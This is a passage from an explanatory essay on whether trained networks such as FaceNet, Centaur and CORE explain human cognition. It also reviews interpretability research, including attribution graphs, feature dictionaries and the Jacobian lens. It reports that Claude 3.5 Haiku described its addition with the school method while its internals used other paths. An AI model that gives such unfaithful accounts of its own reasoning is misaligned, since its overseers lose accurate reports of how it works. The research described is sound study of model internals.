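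The recipe and the data together yield predictions that could fail. If the other-race effect comes from training, networks trained only on Asian faces should do better on Asian faces than on White ones, and training on both groups should shrink the gap. Guy and colleagues cite studies that found both results. If networks trained only on Asian faces had still done better on White ones, that would have been strong evidence against this explanation.

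But this works only if researchers know the data beforehand. *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (2022) reports that one network did better with East Asian faces than with Caucasian ones on morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. Other researchers had found that algorithms from China tended to make fewer false matches on East Asian faces, but it wasn't clear whether this came from the training data or from something else in the algorithms. If researchers just assume that the data favoured whichever group the network handles better, no result could contradict them, so the assumption explains nothing. Kitcher saw the same danger in his own account. "God wanted it" would unify every fact, so he required that a pattern of argument restrict what people can derive from it.

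The objection is harder to answer for brains, because nobody can list everything a person has seen or write down the brain's objective. If theorists can choose both after seeing how people behave, the theory rules out almost nothing. But researchers can sometimes find people whose experience differs in a known way. Guy and colleagues cite two studies of people of Asian descent who were adopted by European families when young. In one study the adoptees recognised White faces better than Asian ones, and in the other they recognised both equally well. If experience had no influence, they should have recognised Asian faces better.

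Another study cited by Guy and colleagues suggests that contact with another race after the age of 12 doesn't remove the effect. If a learner's weights changed just as easily at every age, it should probably benefit from later contact too, so a theory of human learning has to include some change with age. Guy and colleagues suggest modelling this by freezing a network's weights once it performs well.

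None of these tests required anyone to understand a network's weights. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* examines Emily Sullivan's 2022 argument that a model doesn't have to be simple or transparent to help scientists understand a phenomenon. She thinks the strength of the evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon matters more. The research on the other-race effect supports her view, because the networks and the adopted people both show what happens when experience changes. But Guy and colleagues claim only that experience is sufficient to produce the effect in an artificial system, not that it is the only cause in people.

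### What the opaque parameters leave unexplained

Even if the weights stay opaque, researchers can explain much of what networks trained with the same recipe and data have in common. They can explain why such networks do better on some groups of faces than on others, and predict which changes to the data or objective would reduce the difference. But to explain how a particular network combines the details of a face into a judgement, or why it makes a mistake no person would make, they need at least a partial account of what the weights do.

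Someone who wants to correct such a mistake needs this account most. Training on more data may not help much. When Schroff and colleagues trained a smaller network for 700 hours on 26 million images, it recognised 85.1 per cent of matching pairs. With 260 million images and the same training time, it recognised 86.2 per cent. Adding more photographs of Anna and Beth would probably teach FaceNet to tell them apart, but an engineer who didn't know why it had confused them would have to test more faces to find other pairs with the same problem.

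## Networks that predict human choices and brain activity

Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet to recognise faces, so any likeness between its mistakes and people's is a by-product. Researchers can also train a network directly on what people do. Such a network might predict people's behaviour better than any theory in psychology and still not explain it, because its weights are as opaque as FaceNet's.

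### Centaur

The best-known network of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which buttons they pressed. In a typical experiment, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the payouts which is better.

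Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues kept those weights fixed and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, its weights form a table of 64 million numbers. The correction is the product of two thin tables, one 8,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 8,000, so training sets only 128,000 numbers. The corrections for the whole network contain about 105 million numbers, or 0.15 per cent of the number of original weights. Gradient descent set them in one pass through the transcripts, with a loss that counted only the participants' choices.

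Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur. They compared it with Llama without the corrections and with a set of standard cognitive models, each designed for one kind of task. They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
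|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A model that always gave the person's choice a probability of 64 per cent would have a loss of 0.44, and at 57 per cent the loss would be 0.56. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

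The other rows cover experiments outside Psych-101. The second row is for the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may bring a reward. Psych-101 presents this task as a story about spaceships, while the new version was about magic carpets. Psych-101 also includes experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three and none on logical reasoning.

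The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants in an experiment, so these models couldn't account for differences between people, such as one being more cautious than another. Centaur's input contains everything the participant has done so far, which carries information about these differences. In a task with three slot machines, the cognitive model had to use parameters from a two-machine task, and it did little better than guessing, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.10.

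Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play through experiments by itself, feeding its choices back in as input. On one slot-machine task, it averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. They suggest that psychologists could use it to try out experiments before recruiting participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) compare such a simulator's value to that of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but conclude that Centaur is not yet reliable enough to serve as one.

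### How much Centaur depends on the task

People fall into habits in repetitive experiments. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A model could ignore the task and assign a probability of 0.8 to a repeat and 0.2 to a switch. Its average loss would be −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50, which is lower than the cognitive models' average of 0.56.

Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when Xie and Zhu removed the task from its input, but it underperformed on other tasks when they removed the participant's earlier choices.

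Researchers at Zhejiang University report similar results in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They changed Centaur's input on the four tasks where it fits people best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it beat the cognitive models on two. Its fit was always worse than with the original text, so the task description does contribute something.

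Centaur's failure to follow the instruction to answer J is less damaging than it seems. Its job is to predict a person's choices, and the person in the transcript kept pressing other buttons, so a human observer would also have stopped expecting J. The results on the bare sequences are more worrying. If a model beats theories of a task without any information about the task, its success can't come from a better account of how people do it.

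Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues raise broader objections in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They say that nobody had severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter to psychological theory, and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. According to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, they found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. They could also get it to respond in 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test. The second result matters less, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on people's choices, not on how long they took. But a theory of short-term memory has to explain why people fail at around seven digits, and there is no obvious reason why a network that keeps the whole transcript available would fail there.

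Bowers and colleagues' third objection is that a model can match human behaviour without working the way people do, and it would apply even if Centaur passed every such test. An analogue clock and a digital clock can agree on the time, but studying one would not show how the other works. The Bernstein Network, a neuroscience organisation, announced Centaur as a model that combines transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Binz and colleagues claim less in their article, where they describe turning the model into a unified theory as the next step.

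In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that Centaur's success is easy to match. They gave ordinary language models a description of how rewards work in the two-step task, and the best had an average loss of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. The comparison is rough because they had to estimate each model's probabilities by sampling many answers. The close match also depended heavily on the information they supplied. When they withheld the current trial's reward from two of the models, the losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing.

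Their main argument doesn't depend on these figures. Many different mechanisms can produce the same choices, and it is unsurprising that a network trained to match people's choices does so. They add that people learn from each outcome during the task, whereas Centaur's weights stay fixed. But a network with fixed weights can still learn during a task by keeping a running estimate in its activations and revising it after every reward, as some very small networks do.

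### Networks small enough to read

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models did, and about as well as much larger recurrent networks. Ji-An and Mattar also co-wrote the Centaur paper, so the two approaches don't come from rival groups.

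With so few units, researchers can plot everything that the network carries forward from one trial to the next. In a network with a single unit, for example, the unit's activity h might represent how strongly an animal prefers the left lever to the right. Under the delta rule, each reward on the left moves h a fixed fraction of the way towards a maximum. If the maximum is 2 and the fraction is 0.3, a reward raises h by 0.6 when h is 0 and by 0.3 when h is 1. These increases form a straight line when plotted against h. If the plot for a trained network curves instead, the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is. Ji-An and colleagues found learning rates that varied in ways the standard models had missed.

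Even a one-unit network of this type has a dozen or more weights. People can understand it because its memory is one number, so a few curves show how each possible outcome changes it. Centaur's activations have thousands of dimensions in every layer, too many to plot this way.

A network with two units can't read instructions, though, or switch from a task about levers to one about magic carpets. The two approaches are hard to rank by accuracy, because Ji-An and colleagues fitted their networks to individuals, while Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people who weren't in its training data. Psychologists can learn more from the small networks about how a particular animal learns from reward, but Centaur covers a much wider range of human behavior.

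A readable strategy is still only a hypothesis about the brain, since another mechanism might produce the same choices. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make in a task. The networks' activity correctly predicted qualitative features of recordings from macaque brains, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching behaviour alone.

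### From predictions to a theory

An opaque network can also help researchers find a theory that people can understand. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, have rated each product positively or negatively. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule predicted choices better than the original study's theories but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better).

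Binz and colleagues then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In every case, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. Suppose product A has one positive rating, from the most reliable of four experts, and product B has two, from the two least reliable. The rule always favours B. If people instead give the experts weights of, for example, 1, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.34, A beats B by 1 to 0.78. Binz and colleagues replaced the rule with a weighted average of its two strategies, and the new version scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

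The explanation here is the new rule, which anyone can state in a sentence and test on other products. Researchers used Centaur to find how predictable the choices were and where the first rule went wrong. Centaur's shortcuts could mislead researchers who use it this way, because it might predict a choice from the participant's habits while the researchers look for the reason in the products.

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) tried to build a theory into the model from the start. Their model, CORE, has 452,608 parameters and consists of six layers of memory. Each memory starts empty at the beginning of a session and stores associations. For a single association of strength H, ignoring forgetting, the update is

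H ← H + β(x − H)

where x is what occurred and β is a learning rate. This is the delta rule again. CORE also computes from its current input how fast to learn and forget, and what to retrieve.

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes this dataset as an enlarged successor to Psych-101, covering 208,021 participants. On sessions held back from training, CORE's average loss works out at 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. Some of this gap may come from the data, because CORE had trained on other participants in the same experiments, and Binz and Schulz don't mention retuning Centaur on them. A transformer with the same number and size of layers, trained on the same experiments, is a fairer comparison. Its loss was 0.55, and CORE beat it in all 62 studies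 that the experiments came from.

Binz and Schulz also ran the experiments with CORE in place of the human participants, which partly provides the severe tests that Bowers and colleagues wanted. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies. It did worst on language and social judgement, where people rely on knowledge from outside the laboratory, and it failed to reproduce some effects of planning.

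CORE uses one rule for storing information across very different tasks, but this supports the idea of a single learning algorithm less than it appears to. When Binz and Schulz made CORE store raw inputs instead of prediction errors, its loss rose by less than 2 per cent. Cutting its six layers to one raised the loss by 38 per cent, so architecture contributed far more to the fit than error correction did. The model also does not show how people acquire such a memory, since gradient descent set its parameters to match people's choices. Binz and Schulz concede that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not."

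### Predicting brain activity

A network trained only on text can also predict activity in a brain. Researchers give the same words to a person and a network, record the activity of both, and look for a way to convert one into the other. For one electrode or brain region, the prediction is

ŷ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where the x's are the network's activations and the b's are new weights. Regression chooses the b's that make the squared error small, usually with a penalty on large values. The network's own weights don't change. The researchers fit the b's to part of the recordings, predict the rest, and report how closely prediction and recording correlate.

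Binz and colleagues used this method on brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They fitted separate b's for each person and region on two blocks of scans, then tested them on a third. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues put Centaur's peak correlation at about 0.37, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation. In a second dataset, from people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was only 0.007.

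Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and Samuel Nastase, who proposed direct fit, have used the method to argue that brains and language models share computational principles. In 2022, they and others studied nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to a half-hour podcast, and GPT-2's representation of each word partly predicted the electrode signals even before the word began. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word. They also found signals after each word that reflected how surprising it was.

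In 2025, Goldstein and colleagues extended the approach to about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They used Whisper, a network trained to transcribe speech, and it also predicted brain activity well. Networks with different objectives can therefore predict activity in the same brains, so a good fit doesn't identify the objective.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Brain activity before a word begins could correlate with that word even if the brain predicted nothing. In ordinary speech, "butter" often follows "peanut", so a representation of "butter" can partly predict activity that is only a response to "peanut". Goldstein and colleagues ran controls for such effects. But in 2025, Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same apparent signs of prediction in the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. The existing corrections didn't remove these signs.

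Other good fits come from equally simple sources. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reported in 2024 that sentence length and position accounted for an untrained GPT-2's predictions in one widely used set of scans. Da Pelo and colleagues asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the two-step task. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with real scans. But the researchers had first shown it an example, and some regions are usually more active than others, so it could have reached a high correlation by repeating roughly the same profile every time. The figure isn't comparable with Centaur's 0.37, which measures something harder.

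Even a perfect fit without any such confound would not show that the network works the way the brain does. Suppose a brain region's activity is 2a, where a is some property of a word. A network has two units with activities a + c and a − c, where c is a property that the region doesn't respond to. Adding the two units predicts the region's activity exactly, even though each unit mixes a with c.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues made a similar case about vision in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). Many image networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things have cat fur, so a network that detects texture can predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had separated texture from shape with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which networks tended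 to classify as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments like this one instead of ranking networks by how well they predict brain activity.

Supporters of public rankings replied that the critics had no better model, and that modelling one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that flexible networks let researchers study human cognition broadly without neglecting individual phenomena. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expects the dispute to encourage work that reconciles explanation with prediction. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues maintained their objection to prediction benchmarks in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. The lack of a better model is a good reason to keep using networks, but it doesn't turn a correlation into evidence of a shared mechanism.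 Benchmarks can also include controlled experiments, such as those behind Binz and Schulz's 67 effects.

Toneva (2026) suggests in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that researchers should study networks much as biologists study laboratory animals, by altering them and observing what happens. One such alteration, brain-tuning, trains a language model to match recorded brain activity. After this training, a good fit to similar recordings is as unsurprising as Centaur's fit to human choices, so useful evidence would have to come from the model's predictions about something else.

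The mapping also provides very little evidence about learning. It compares a finished network with an adult brain, and the result would be the same if the network's weights had been copied from a file instead of trained. To test whether a brain and a network learn by the same algorithm, researchers would have to follow both as they learn something new and check whether each experience changes them in the same way.

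## How much can be read from trained weights

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that trained networks have no short description, which may be true of only some networks. Researchers can test this by trying to explain how a particular network works and checking whether the explanation predicts its behavior. They first need to know whether their methods can recover a mechanism at all.

### What standard methods found in a microprocessor

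Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip from an early Atari games console. The researchers simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, but the methods failed to explain the chip.

Neuroscientists often study what stops working when part of a brain is damaged, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors only carry out simple steps, such as adding binary digits, and aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

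Other methods gave misleading or incomplete results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, although they have no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In one game, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

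These findings don't describe the process an engineering student learns, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also think someone who understood binary numbers and looked specifically for an adder might have found one. Interpretability researchers had one of their clearest successes under similar conditions, with a network that does only one kind of sum.

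### Features and circuits

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one step of the computation, for example by combining features for wheels and windows into a feature for cars.

Most units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read circuits directly from the weights between units, as they could if every unit represented one feature. A common explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units.

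For example, two units can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Feature A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A later unit that ignores negative values would detect only A. But if all three features are present, their patterns add up to (0, 0), and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

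To find these patterns in a real network, researchers train a second, much wider network to reconstruct the first one's activity from a large dictionary of learned features, using only a few at a time. People then name each feature by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did not need such a dictionary to work out how a network adds. Their network does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, four hours after ten is two, because the count starts again at 12. In their task the count starts again at 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. They trained the network, a small transformer with over 220,000 weights, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

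The network represents each number as a position on a circle. If the circle has 113 equal steps, 70 is 70/113 of a full turn and 60 is 60/113. Adding them gives 130/113, or one full turn plus 17/113, so the sum is at position 17.

A network can store a position on a circle as two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. The first layer supplies these for both inputs, and the next layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

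cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the inputs, and w = 2πk/113 is the angle of one step around the circle, where k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around it. The last layer gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one circle, the right answer would score barely higher than its neighbours on the circle, 1 against 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

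Hasson and colleagues warned that researchers can mistake a by-product of the data for a rule the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues checked their account in several ways. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing these units' activity with the formula's values didn't change the network's accuracy. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in 1.4 million output scores.

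Nanda and colleagues also deleted everything from the output scores except the five frequencies. The loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the predictions worse. The middle layer passes its results on as ten patterns of activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they deleted those ten patterns instead, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing. Jonas and Kording's tests on the chip were less informative because they disabled one transistor at a time, without a hypothesis about which ones worked together.

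A few lines of trigonometry describe what this network's weights do, so the weights are not opaque. But Lillicrap and Kording could accept this, because arithmetic has none of the arbitrary details that make knowledge about balloons hard to compress.

Not all networks add this way, either. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that changing the training settings could produce a different procedure for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description that would cover these procedures. Similar waves appear in other architectures, according to *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to related operations, such as combining two ways of reordering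 a list. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other calculations on the same kind of clock are harder to analyse exactly, because there is no neat formula to look for.

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one tiny network, but what they learned may help with larger ones. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion weights represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and appear to add by a similar rotation.

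### Tracing a sentence through a large model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model that imitates much of Haiku's computation using 30 million features. For any text, they could then draw an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another in producing the next word. A companion article, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

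The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. Both paths then lead to features that favour saying "Austin".

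The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas sentence with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be surprising if it had only memorised the original sentence. But the graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step reasoning.

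The model also adds differently from Nanda and colleagues' network. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model to explain its answer, it output the standard school method of carrying the one. This explanation did not match the two paths, so finding out how the model added required examining its internals.

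The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no obvious sum. For example, it helps predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers also found signs of planning, even though language models generate one word at a time. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model started the next line. At the same point in 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word of their choice, and the model ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the training recipe that a model chooses its rhymes in advance or uses an addition table to date journal articles.

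These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graphs include the difference as an unexplained remainder. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, so the method leaves those patterns unexplained. When the method works, an experienced researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand the graph for a single prompt, and longer to test it.

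### Dictionaries that disagree

Feature dictionaries also depend partly on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the dictionaries' random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. The disagreement appeared in several models and dictionary designs, though an older type of dictionary was more consistent.

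One possible reason is that different sets of features can describe the same activity. A dictionary could represent a black cat with one feature for "black" and another for "cat", or with a single feature for "black cat". The single feature shortens the description but takes up an extra place in the dictionary, and training could produce either version by chance. Features can also be more specific than their labels suggest. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to texts about law and government in Texas, although the sentence in that example has little to do with law.

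The Sacramento result still holds, because replacing the features changed the original model's answer, whatever one calls them. But researchers shouldn't treat a dictionary as a complete list of a model's features, since the model may represent something the dictionary has no feature for.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a "Jacobian lens" to estimate how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's score for each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. This method doesn't require training a dictionary.

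Suppose raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score for "France" by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The slopes are 2 and 4, which average 3, so an activation of 2 contributes about 6 to the score. A real layer has thousands of activations, so the slopes form a large table, which Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts. Ranking the words by score shows which ones the activations push the model toward, even if it never outputs them. Backpropagation computes the slopes, so they don't depend on a random start, and nobody has to invent labels for them.

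When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But as it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the representations that the lens identifies. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text and understood its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. The lens therefore reveals something important, but it doesn't show how the model produces grammatical sentences, which is what linguists would most like to know.

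The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The words it lists can show a model's conclusion without showing the computation that produced it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can at least try the method.

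### Writing an ability into the weights

Lillicrap and Kording proposed a harder test of understanding. They suggested that a useful language for describing trained networks would let people write code that builds a network for recognising images or playing Go, without any training. To write that code, people would need some idea of what each part of the network should do.

Researchers can already do this for simple procedures. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a program that converts written instructions into the weights of a transformer. Interpretability researchers can test their methods on these networks, whose workings they already understand, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip.

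Adding an ability to an existing language model is harder, because the new parts have to work with representations that nobody designed. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) reviews several attempts. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues found in November 2026 that advanced language models can read and edit another network's weights much as they do computer code. One edit removed a fault in a reasoning model, but Takehi and colleagues noted that such edits uncover existing skills rather than add new ones. In other projects, AI agents wrote three-digit addition into GPT-2 and built a 12-digit adder in ten new layers placed in front of a small Qwen model.

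In Rivadeneira Quintero's own preprint, also from November 2026, the AI agent Claude Code added attention heads and units to the existing layers of two language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. It didn't use backpropagation through the models or fit any weights to the answers in examples. Nearly every added part has a gate that multiplies its output by zero unless the prompt has the expected form, so the additions should not affect unrelated text.

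For multiplication, the agent could run the model at most 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time and numbers of up to six digits. Rivadeneira Quintero then tested the modules on numbers of up to 20 digits that the agent had never seen. At lengths the original models couldn't handle, the modules averaged 100.0 per cent in both Qwen and Gemma. Fine-tuning with the same kind of small correction that turned Llama into Centaur, on as many examples as the agent's budget allowed, reached 1.3 per cent in Qwen and 2.1 per cent in Gemma.

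The comparison somewhat favors the agent. Discussing a similar test on addition, Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges that other training methods work better on longer numbers. Fine-tuning also did about as well as the written modules on most of the reasoning puzzles in the study.

For one of the addition modules, the agent supplied the procedure but had to discover how the model represents digits and their positions. An attention head first checks that the word "Reply" is in the expected place in the prompt. Other heads measure the length of the numbers and, for each digit of the answer, fetch the two digits that line up with it. Later layers compute whether there is a carry from the columns to the right. The last layer adds the carry to the two digits and raises the score for the last digit of the result.

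Knowing the procedure also made it possible to predict a weakness that the tests had missed, whereas nobody can predict FaceNet's mistakes this way. The module checks only a limited number of columns for a carry, so it can fail when a carry has to pass through a long run of columns whose digits add up to 9. In 444,444,445 + 555,555,555, for example, the carry from the last column has to pass through all eight of the others. A run of five to eight such columns can cause a wrong answer, depending on the module. Random test problems rarely contain one, because two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five starts at any given place only about once in 100,000 times.

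These results meet only part of Lillicrap and Kording's test. The method for multiplying long numbers is already in schoolbooks, and the agent's manual included a working design from earlier sessions. For two kinds of puzzle, following directions and evaluating logical expressions, the agent had to work out the design itself, and it produced working modules in 17 of 20 sessions. But programmers already know how to write procedures for those tasks too. Nobody knows a short procedure for recognising a cat, and none exists if the compression argument is right.

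The modules are also very narrow. Combining the modules for six puzzle tasks raised Qwen's score on a standard set of 24 tasks from 20 to 41, above the 35 scored by a model nearly five times as large, but the scores on the other 18 tasks didn't change. The modules are designed for prompts in a fixed form. Most still worked when the wording changed in ways the agent knew to expect, but one module's score fell to 77 per cent on one task.

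The agent also did not need to understand the abilities the models already had. In 54 of 55 sessions, it left all the original weights unchanged. The modules do not make it any clearer how Qwen forms a grammatical sentence.

People may not understand the new modules, either. One multiplication module has 100 attention heads and 6,252 units. People can read the code that set the modules' weights, but Rivadeneira Quintero doesn't systematically compare the modules with the agent's description of them, leaving that to future work. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that a future AI might understand networks that people never could. That could help engineers, but it wouldn't give psychologists an explanation they could follow.

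The evidence comes from a single preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the tests and the criteria for success in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results. But the code and test sets won't be available until a peer-reviewed outlet publishes the work, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly until then. The modules' accuracy may also depend on the hardware. On a laptop, three of the five Qwen modules for multiplication gave the same wrong answer as the original model to a 20-digit problem that all five had solved on the usual machines.

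## Explaining a trained network by how it was trained

If the training recipe explains more than the weights do, interpretability researchers should study networks during training as well as afterwards. Naomi Saphra made this case in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), whose title refers to methods that look only at a network's final state and ignore how it got there. She argued that people readily invent a purpose for whatever they find, so without the training history it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis.

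### What a finished network can hide

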